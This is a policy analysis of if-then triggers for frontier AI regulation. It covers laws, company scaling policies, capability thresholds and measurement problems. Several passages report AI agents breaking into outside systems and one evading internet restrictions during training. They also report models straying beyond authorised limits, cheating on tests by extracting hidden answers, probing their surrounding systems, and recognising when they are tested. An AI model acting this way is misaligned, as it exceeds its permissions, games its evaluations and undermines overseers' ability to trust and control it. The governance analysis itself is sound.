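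California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The invented company would need about 290 days to reach that threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Revenue shows which companies can afford the paperwork, but gives almost no indication of whether a particular model is dangerous.

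Those larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it will do if so. The state sets the computation and revenue thresholds that determine which developers are covered, but each developer sets its own capability thresholds. A developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. It can amend the framework if it publishes any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

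SB 53 therefore legally obliges a company to carry out its published intentions until it changes them. A company can limit this effect by writing a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic states in its scaling policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised this arrangement. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin thinks Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally.

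From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review definitions such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend whether to change them. Any change requires a new law, and legislators can ignore the recommendations, just as Congress can ignore Medicare's funding warning.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar thresholds for computation and revenue. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit could address a weakness of the company frameworks, because an outsider would check whether the developer had kept its promises. It would help less with a promise that leaves everything to the developer's judgement.

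### A trigger that the EU dropped

The EU also considered tying another part of the AI Act to a different kind of trigger, the readiness of technical standards. The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but the standards that would help companies comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the rules a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready. Even without that confirmation, the rules would start by 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and by 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

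Parliament and the member governments dropped the trigger and kept the two dates as fixed deadlines. The amending law entered into force in July 2026. Companies now know when they must comply, which they could not have known while waiting for the Commission's decision. But the duties could take effect before good standards exist, or stay on hold for months after the standards are ready.

The proposed signpost was also flawed because companies help write European standards, and some that wanted a later start could have influenced when the standards were finished. The backstop dates would have limited any delay, but they also meant that the trigger could only have made the duties start earlier. By removing the trigger, lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start in exchange for certainty.

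### Agreeing on responses before the evidence arrives

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed using conditional rules more broadly. They wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matched possible developments, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still discuss what to do if it happened. Researchers would also have a reason to look for the evidence needed to choose between responses.

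A blueprint of this kind is more like a pathways map than a commitment, since legislators would still have to choose which responses to enact, and some developments may call for several at once. Having drafts to work from could save them time, just as a finished engineering design does for a council that needs a new pipe. The blueprint could also include demonstrated harms, which the company frameworks largely leave out because the companies want to act before a catastrophe.

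In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and outlines conditions that legislation could impose on the pace of development. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI's use in improving itself, and measures to control the overall pace. Regulators could block the training or use of a model if they found the risk unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The declaring body would then be outside the company, unlike in the three company frameworks.

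Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that one part of the plan would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety work. If each new model helps to build the next, and the developer does no other work on the next one during the wait, the effect would depend on how fast development was already going.

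| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60–90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240–270 days |
| 60 days | 74 days | 120–150 days |
| 20 days | 34 days | 80–110 days |

The longer wait makes a 180-day cycle between a third and a half longer, and a 20-day cycle at least four times as long. It therefore slows development most when AI is improving itself fastest, without anyone having to measure how much of the progress comes from AI. But someone has to decide when a model is "much more capable" than the last, and a developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Developers would also continue some work with older models, so the delay would be shorter than in the table.

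Amodei's essay also contains two conditions for Anthropic's plans, both of which depend on the company's own judgement. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well a model's goals match what its developers intend). Business Today reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

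## What have AI developers done when their thresholds were reached?

Events have not yet tested whether Anthropic would stop if it decided that AI could not be built safely, but they have tested some of its narrower promises and some of OpenAI's. The table lists five occasions when either company concluded that its models had reached a published threshold, or that it could no longer rule this out.

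| Date | Model | Threshold | The company's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Helps people with basic technical training to obtain weapons of mass destruction | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated it as met, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated it as met, as a precaution |
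| August–September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out on 7 August; judged it met by 1 September |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's expected future models | Automated AI research | Declared it met |

The company strengthened its safeguards on the first four occasions. It concluded that the model had the capability only in Astra's case. In the other three, it acted because it was unsure whether the model had the capability.

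### Acting on a doubt

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 it released all its models at the second level, which protects against opportunistic thieves and includes training models to refuse dangerous requests. The third level has to withstand more sophisticated attackers, though not hostile states.

The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless tests showed that it was comfortably below. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4, releasing it with the third level of safeguards although the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

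*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could do this without delaying the release because it had begun the work while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need it. Separate AI classifiers now check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which helps because the weights are very large files. In an invented example, if the weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and only 20 gigabytes a day could leave, a thief would need 100 days to take them, and somebody would probably notice.

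Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made the rule a little easier to meet by narrowing the third level's security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state.

Anthropic had also dropped an older promise. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", meaning the fourth and third safety levels, but had reached the third without doing so. Anthropic told him that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text, and that its current policy stated which capabilities would require the fourth level. But Anthropic had not said what the fourth level's safeguards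 would be.

OpenAI acted similarly at High, the lower of its two levels. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described in June 2025 the safeguards it was building as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July it applied them to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, although it wrote in the accompanying safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It made the same kind of choice for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

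These were fairly easy tests because in each case the company had worked out the main safeguards before it needed them and could still release the model. Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to introduce the third level on its own and at reasonable cost.

### Astra and the order to halt

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's higher level, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

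OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of models at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not specify them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published that April, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

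On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence it had by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways through the defences of both.

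| What the 2025 framework provided | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls on 7 August, 25 days before it declared the threshold met |
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls and held back its largest training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work |
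| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and again before release | Added monitoring and isolation to training, and concluded by 1 September that the safeguards were good enough for release |
| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Was still describing the update as future work on 18 August |

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal finding on 1 September, OpenAI probably complied, because its new requirements were in place by then. If it began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule the capability out, OpenAI trained and tested Astra when it should have stopped. The framework supports the later date slightly better, because it requires extra safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but requires a halt when a model actually has the capability. Anthropic's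 old policy would have been clearer, because it treated a model as having passed a threshold if the company could not rule that out.

The order is also easy to lift. It lapses once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to see or approve them. OpenAI wrote the order 16 months before it needed it, but did much of the detailed work on safeguards only in the last few weeks. A council would be in a similar position if it set a trigger for its emergency pipe but left the engineering until the reservoir had nearly fallen to the trigger level.

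Even so, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Monitoring models in training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. When it announced these measures, OpenAI did not invoke the clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful.

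It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI published its test results without a pass mark, though staff are supposed to set one for each safeguard under the framework. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's own tests. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

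### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching its higher levels, whereas OpenAI had left its highest level blank and filled it in under pressure. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, summarises the original promise as one to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

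Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the one where it is ahead, the promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. London's flood planners also find it hard to measure the rate of sea-level rise, but they have decades to do it.

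Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but ambiguous evidence made a weak case for that. Meanwhile, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Anthropic also doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that found the highest of RAND's five security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

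The strongest of these reasons is that a careful company might pause while careless rivals carried on. Ambiguous test results are a weaker reason, because the old policy already required Anthropic to treat a doubtful model as dangerous, and Anthropic says it did so. The ambiguity made it harder for Anthropic to persuade others, but not to follow its own rule. The RAND example is also weaker, because it concerns security one level above what Anthropic now recommends to the industry for its most serious thresholds.

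Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression.

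On this account, version 3.0 openly states a condition that was there from the start. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but a weaker one to people who relied on the promise. An employee may have joined Anthropic, or a legislator may have trusted it to regulate itself, because they thought it would stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

Critics had predicted this. Lovely objected in 2025 that Anthropic judged its own compliance and would face no penalty for breaking the policy beyond some damage to its reputation. A safety researcher at a leading AI company had told him that voluntary rules would work only until developers came close to human-level AI, when competition would take over. Anthropic replied that it couldn't simply change its commitments at any time, because the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.0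 had to go through the same procedure, which can make changes slower and more orderly but did not protect the promise to pause.

Under the old policy, a threshold for AI research applied to any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept a much higher one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

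Some of the old requirement survived. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The company published such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway, and version 3.0 requires regular risk reports that cover sabotage by AI systems. But the trigger was dropped when it was about to bind the company, much as Sweden's parliament softened its pension rule just before the first cut.

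Anthropic has revised its policy more often since version 3.0. It issued four new versions in the 29 months up to and including that one, and another four in the next four and a half months. One of these strengthened outside checks by giving the trust its powers over external reviews. Another, in May 2026, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February text covered a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts. The May text covers one that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need, which looks like a higher threshold. Anthropic said the new threshold tracked the danger better, which may be true, but frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to know which version a future model will have to meet.

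### Pauses that no threshold required

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work, and OpenAI stopped more in September.

OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

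The companies' own rules contained little that required these steps.

| Step | Closest existing rule | Did the rule require the step? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Review the safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working | No, only a review |
| Anthropic's pause of tests and training environments | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | No |
| OpenAI's wider pause in September | Sufficiently minimise the risk of a Critical model during development | Arguably |
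| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Probably, if the model was at the Critical level |

OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model before any large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But it didn't make clear whether a test counted as internal use, and OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which models used tools. The company later concluded that the safeguards it applied to customers' use would have prevented the July incident. It had guarded the released product more closely than the research behind it, as a framework concerned mainly with release would encourage.

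Anthropic had clarified in April, in version 3.1 of its policy, that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the summer pauses were acts of discretion. They show that the companies will sometimes stop without a rule requiring it, at least for a few weeks and after a public embarrassment.

OpenAI also adopted new conditional rules as a result of its experience. Its monitoring system now sends the most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This trigger is much narrower than a capability threshold, but it is easier to apply because it has a fixed time limit and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

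On 20 September, after the new controls were introduced, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, without specifying how much confidence would be enough.

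A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI may simply have been applying its framework, since it could hardly claim to have minimised the risk from a model that had Critical cyber capabilities and strayed beyond its instructions. If so, this is the best example so far of a rule keeping a finished model off the market. But a company might shelve such a model even without a rule, because customers wouldn't want it.

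Anthropic has postponed its next model's main training to January, which looks like another voluntary pause. The company declared its threshold for automated AI research met in November, but crossing that threshold requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on rivals.

### Companies as their own examiners

In each of these cases, the developer ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do. Outsiders sometimes interpret the same evidence differently, as METR did with Anthropic's mid-July models.

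Companies report some of their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The second lapse matters more, because a weak test can miss a dangerous capability. OpenAI likewise treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model crossed a threshold without anyone noticing, it would not appear in the record.

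Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers only procedure, so it should catch a late report or a skipped meeting but would not reveal whether the company had reached the right conclusion about a model.

The record is also short, with only five occasions at two companies. Four involved a particular model, and each time the company released the model or prepared it for release. None of the five shows what a company would do if its rule required it to abandon a year's work while a rival moved ahead. The companies might also have introduced some of the same safeguards without a threshold, to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. Anthropic says that its policy did drive the development of its classifiers. Its staff are in a good position to know, but no one can test what the company would have done in 2025 without the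 policy.

### Conditions from 2020

Some critics think that a list of published thresholds makes the record look better than it is, because companies wrote the thresholds late and moved some of them as models improved. They propose retroactive if-then commitments, in which developers would ask what conditions they would have written several years ago and then do what they would have promised at the time.

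Someone drafting such a rule in 2020 might have written that developers must pause if an AI system appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developers' aims. The critics argue that models have since done this or come very close. They say a safety rule should apply when a system looks dangerous, even without proof, so doubt about the evidence is no excuse for failing to pause. Since nobody in 2020 knew what the right safeguards would be, they think the pause should last until safety researchers agree on them and the companies have put them in place.

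The obvious reply is that people have learned something since 2020. When a weak model deceives its testers, researchers can study that tendency in a model that may not be able to do much harm. Supporters of if-then commitments can therefore argue that a pause in 2023 would have prevented useful research on better models while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe. Some critics agree that a short pause would have achieved little by itself, but would still have wanted one because it might have made later pauses easier to arrange.

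Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication is a documented example of such learning. In its 2023 policy, the threshold was roughly the ability of a model to copy itself, survive and acquire resources without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that a model with these abilities, to the degree it first had in mind, would not need the third level of safeguards. If it had kept the original condition, it might have spent much effort responding to the wrong signal, as the Bank of England would have done by raising interest rates as soon as unemployment reached 7%.

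But a developer will find this reply convincing whenever a condition becomes hard to meet. Outsiders can look at the reason for a change and at its timing. Anthropic revised the replication threshold because its view of the danger had changed, whereas it dropped the promise to pause largely because of what rivals might do. A revision made eight days before a release, or two weeks after the company reported trouble ruling a threshold out, deserves more suspicion than one made when no model is close.

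The retroactive argument has a similar weakness. Hardly anyone wrote these conditions down in 2020, so its supporters can choose, in hindsight, the conditions that models have met and leave out any that now look silly. The proposed pause might also never end, because safety researchers disagree about a great deal.

Even so, the events of 2026 make the imagined condition look less naive than it did when models could only produce text. After its agents broke into another company's systems without permission, OpenAI paused some of its work, as the imagined 2020 rule would have required. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, when it was satisfied with its own new controls, but the rule would have required other people to be satisfied as well.

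## Can a rule written in advance handle a surprise nobody listed?

Anyone writing conditions for AI in 2020 would have had to guess which dangers to list, and even a good list could have failed. A listed danger may arrive before the safeguards are ready, the test for it may stop working as models improve, or a danger may appear that nobody thought to list. Drafters can do most about the first problem, because they can set the trigger lower.

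### Listed dangers that arrive early

Counting back from the point of failure works for AI as it does for London's flood walls. If a safeguard takes 12 months to prepare and the capability doubles every seven months, work must start when models reach about 30% of the dangerous level, or 12.5% if the capability doubles every four months.

The best-known estimates of this growth come from METR, which measures the length of task a model can finish half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes similar estimates for cyberattack tasks, but with an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability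 advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from its estimate of 8 months in November 2025. Using METR's results, AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites another news report for the newest figure, about 3.6 months, from METR's November 2026 update.

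Laws take much longer. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) points out that the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the EU approved it in March 2024, 35 months later. The act's duties start between six and 36 months after publication. The table shows how low a trigger would have to be with lead times of 12 and 35 months.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Trigger with a 12-month lead time | Trigger with a 35-month lead time |
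|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 35% of the dangerous level | 5% |
| 7 months | METR, software tasks since 2019 | 30% | 3% |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 4 months | AISI's reading of METR's results, May 2026 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports it | 10% | 0.1% |

Writing the rule early helps because legislators finish the slowest part, passing the law, before any model reaches the trigger. If a law already requires a safeguard at a certain capability level, the only lead time needed is for preparing the safeguard. Even quick legislation uses up a lot of warning time. The EU took eight months to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, and a capability that doubles every four months would grow fourfold in that time.

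The percentages apply only if someone has defined the danger on the same scale as the measurement. Suppose models become dangerous when they can finish tasks that take an expert 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the safeguard takes 12 months to prepare, work on it must start when models can finish 49-hour tasks if the length of task they can finish doubles every seven months, or 16-hour tasks if it doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks of about one working week. There would still be a little time before work had to start on the slower trend, but on the faster one it should have started nearly five months ago.

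A mistake about the growth rate can therefore delay a safeguard by months. If officials had used AISI's November 2025 estimate to set a trigger for a 12-month safeguard, and the February estimate was correct, the safeguard would have been about five months late.

Growth may also speed up after work has begun. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models, but the public version of its analysis omits most of the reasoning for that share. Even specialists seem to have been surprised. Thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential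 RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In August, Anthropic did not think its models had reached its threshold for automated research, but in November it declared the threshold met.

Suppose a capability doubles every four months, and a developer starts building a safeguard that takes 12 months when models reach 12.5% of the dangerous level, the starting point recommended in the table. If the doubling time drops to two months halfway through the work, models reach the dangerous level after nine months, three months before the safeguard is ready.

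Governments may also learn late that a model has reached a trigger. Inc. Russia reports that AISI raised this in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026, saying that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Once a company releases a model, its safeguards may protect the public only briefly, until open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

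Growth may be slower in ordinary work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, he writes, the length of task that models finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If the danger depends on success in messy real projects, the triggers in the table may be too low. But an attacker may need only one clean, checkable success, such as breaking into a server, and can try many times. So the right growth rate for each threshold depends on the danger it covers.

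### When the test stops measuring the danger

A tide gauge can measure any water level that matters to London's planners, but a test of AI models gives little information once they get nearly everything right. Since May 2026, the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried the warning that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

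Even below that level, the estimates can be very imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The Decoder reports that the estimate for this model is either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counts the cheating, and that METR considers neither figure reliable. If a law had set a trigger at 40 hours, the company and a critic could each have cited one of these figures to argue over whether the model had reached it.

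Testers can write harder tests, but these take time to build too. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, and that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours. METR added much longer tasks to its own suite in November 2026. The full title of the report on the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends "and are getting harder to measure".

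A test can also overstate a danger. Companies can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and most tests use the same kind of work. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could pass a threshold for automated research because it codes well, yet still be poor at choosing what to study. Good behaviour in a test may also be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

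Training computation, the trigger legislators prefer, has become a less reliable indicator of capability. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts in more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January.

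A model's capabilities also depend on how much computation it uses to answer, which a limit on training computation doesn't cover. AISI tested models with different budgets of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. About 8% of the cyber tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million tokens, as The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports. Two people with the same model can therefore have quite different capabilities, depending on how many tokens they use.

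Reuel and Undheim warned in 2024 that better algorithms could make the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations obsolete, and that companies might split a model into several that each stayed just below it. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so a developer could build it without reaching the threshold. The Commission can lower or raise the threshold, but it has to choose which purpose matters more, because it would need to lower the number to keep covering the same danger and raise it to cover only the most advanced models.

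### A danger missing from the list

Better tests don't help if nobody is testing for the right thing. The company that pumps water through hot rock in the invented town pauses when its instruments show strain in the fault. With 10% false alarms and 20% missed alarms, this rule is worth £4.8 million a winter. But suppose in some winters the pumping also forces arsenic into the town's drinking water, at a total cost of £60 million for the winter. Nobody has thought of this, and the strain instruments show nothing, so the company keeps pumping.

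If the chance of such a winter is q, the rule is worth 4.8 × (1 − q) − 60 × q. This is zero when q is about 7%, the break-even chance at which the town would do just as well by never pumping. Suppose the council adds a general clause that lets an engineer stop the pumps whenever something looks wrong. If she stops them in time in half of the arsenic winters and never stops them needlessly, the break-even chance rises to about 14%. The table, in millions of pounds, also shows what happens if she needlessly stops them in a tenth of the ordinary winters when they would have run.

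| Chance of an arsenic winter | Original rule | General clause, no needless stops | General clause, 10% needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 2% | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 7% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 10% | −1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 14% | −4.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With these needless stops, the clause is worth having only if the chance of an arsenic winter is above about 1.6%. If the engineer stopped the pumps in half of the ordinary winters as well as half of the dangerous ones, her decisions would be no better than a coin toss, and the break-even chance would return to 7%. A worse hazard changes the result more than a better engineer does. If the unlisted hazard cost £600 million, the original rule would be worthless once the chance of that hazard reached 0.8%.

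Nobody can put a number on q, because the hazard is by definition one that nobody has thought of. The calculation only shows that an unlisted danger, even a fairly unlikely one, can cancel all the value of a good rule for a listed danger.

The original proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk, and general-purpose models didn't fit because they have no single use. Negotiators added provisions for these models midway, as the models spread. Reuel and Undheim think that if the models had taken off after the act passed, it might have been largely ineffective against them. More recently, AISI saw the two OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy carry out original security research on their own, which it had not seen models do before. It discovered this by studying what the models did as well as whether they passed.

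### Provisions for unlisted dangers

The simplest precaution is to monitor more kinds of things. If the town had three independent strain instruments, each with the original error rates, and paused when at least two showed strain, the rule would be worth £6.5 million a winter instead of £4.8 million. But none of them would detect the arsenic. Testing the drinking water would do more good than adding a fourth strain instrument, even if nobody knew beforehand what the tests might find. An AI regulator could likewise monitor test results, computation, numbers of users and the pace of research.

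But these signposts may fail together, because a model that has learned to exploit one test can probably exploit others. Adding signposts also produces more false alarms if any one of them can stop the work. With ten independent signposts, each giving a false alarm in 10% of ordinary winters, the town would pause needlessly in 65% of those winters.

A trigger based on harm covers causes that nobody listed, because it depends on what happened and not on why. The town could stop pumping whenever an unusual number of residents fell ill. For AI, the OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* recommends tracking incidents and hazards to find early signs of a problem, as the OECD does with its public monitor. The objection is that someone has to get hurt first, and that rare disasters give little warning. A hazard with a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 60%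 chance of causing none in ten years.

Near misses are more informative because they are more common. If they happen ten times as often, the chance of ten years without one is only about one in a thousand. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 could have served as triggers of this kind if the companies' rules had included any. But if reporting a near miss automatically stops a company's work, its staff have a reason to leave it unreported or describe it as something else. A regulator can reduce this problem by penalising concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and by letting outsiders file reports.

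Under Walker's reassessment clause, drafters need to list only the assumptions whose failure would reopen the plan, which is easier than listing everything that could go wrong. Reuel and Undheim suggest similar criteria for the AI Act, which would make legislators revisit the definition of systemic risk. One criterion could be that a developer matches the best systems with a tenth of the computation.

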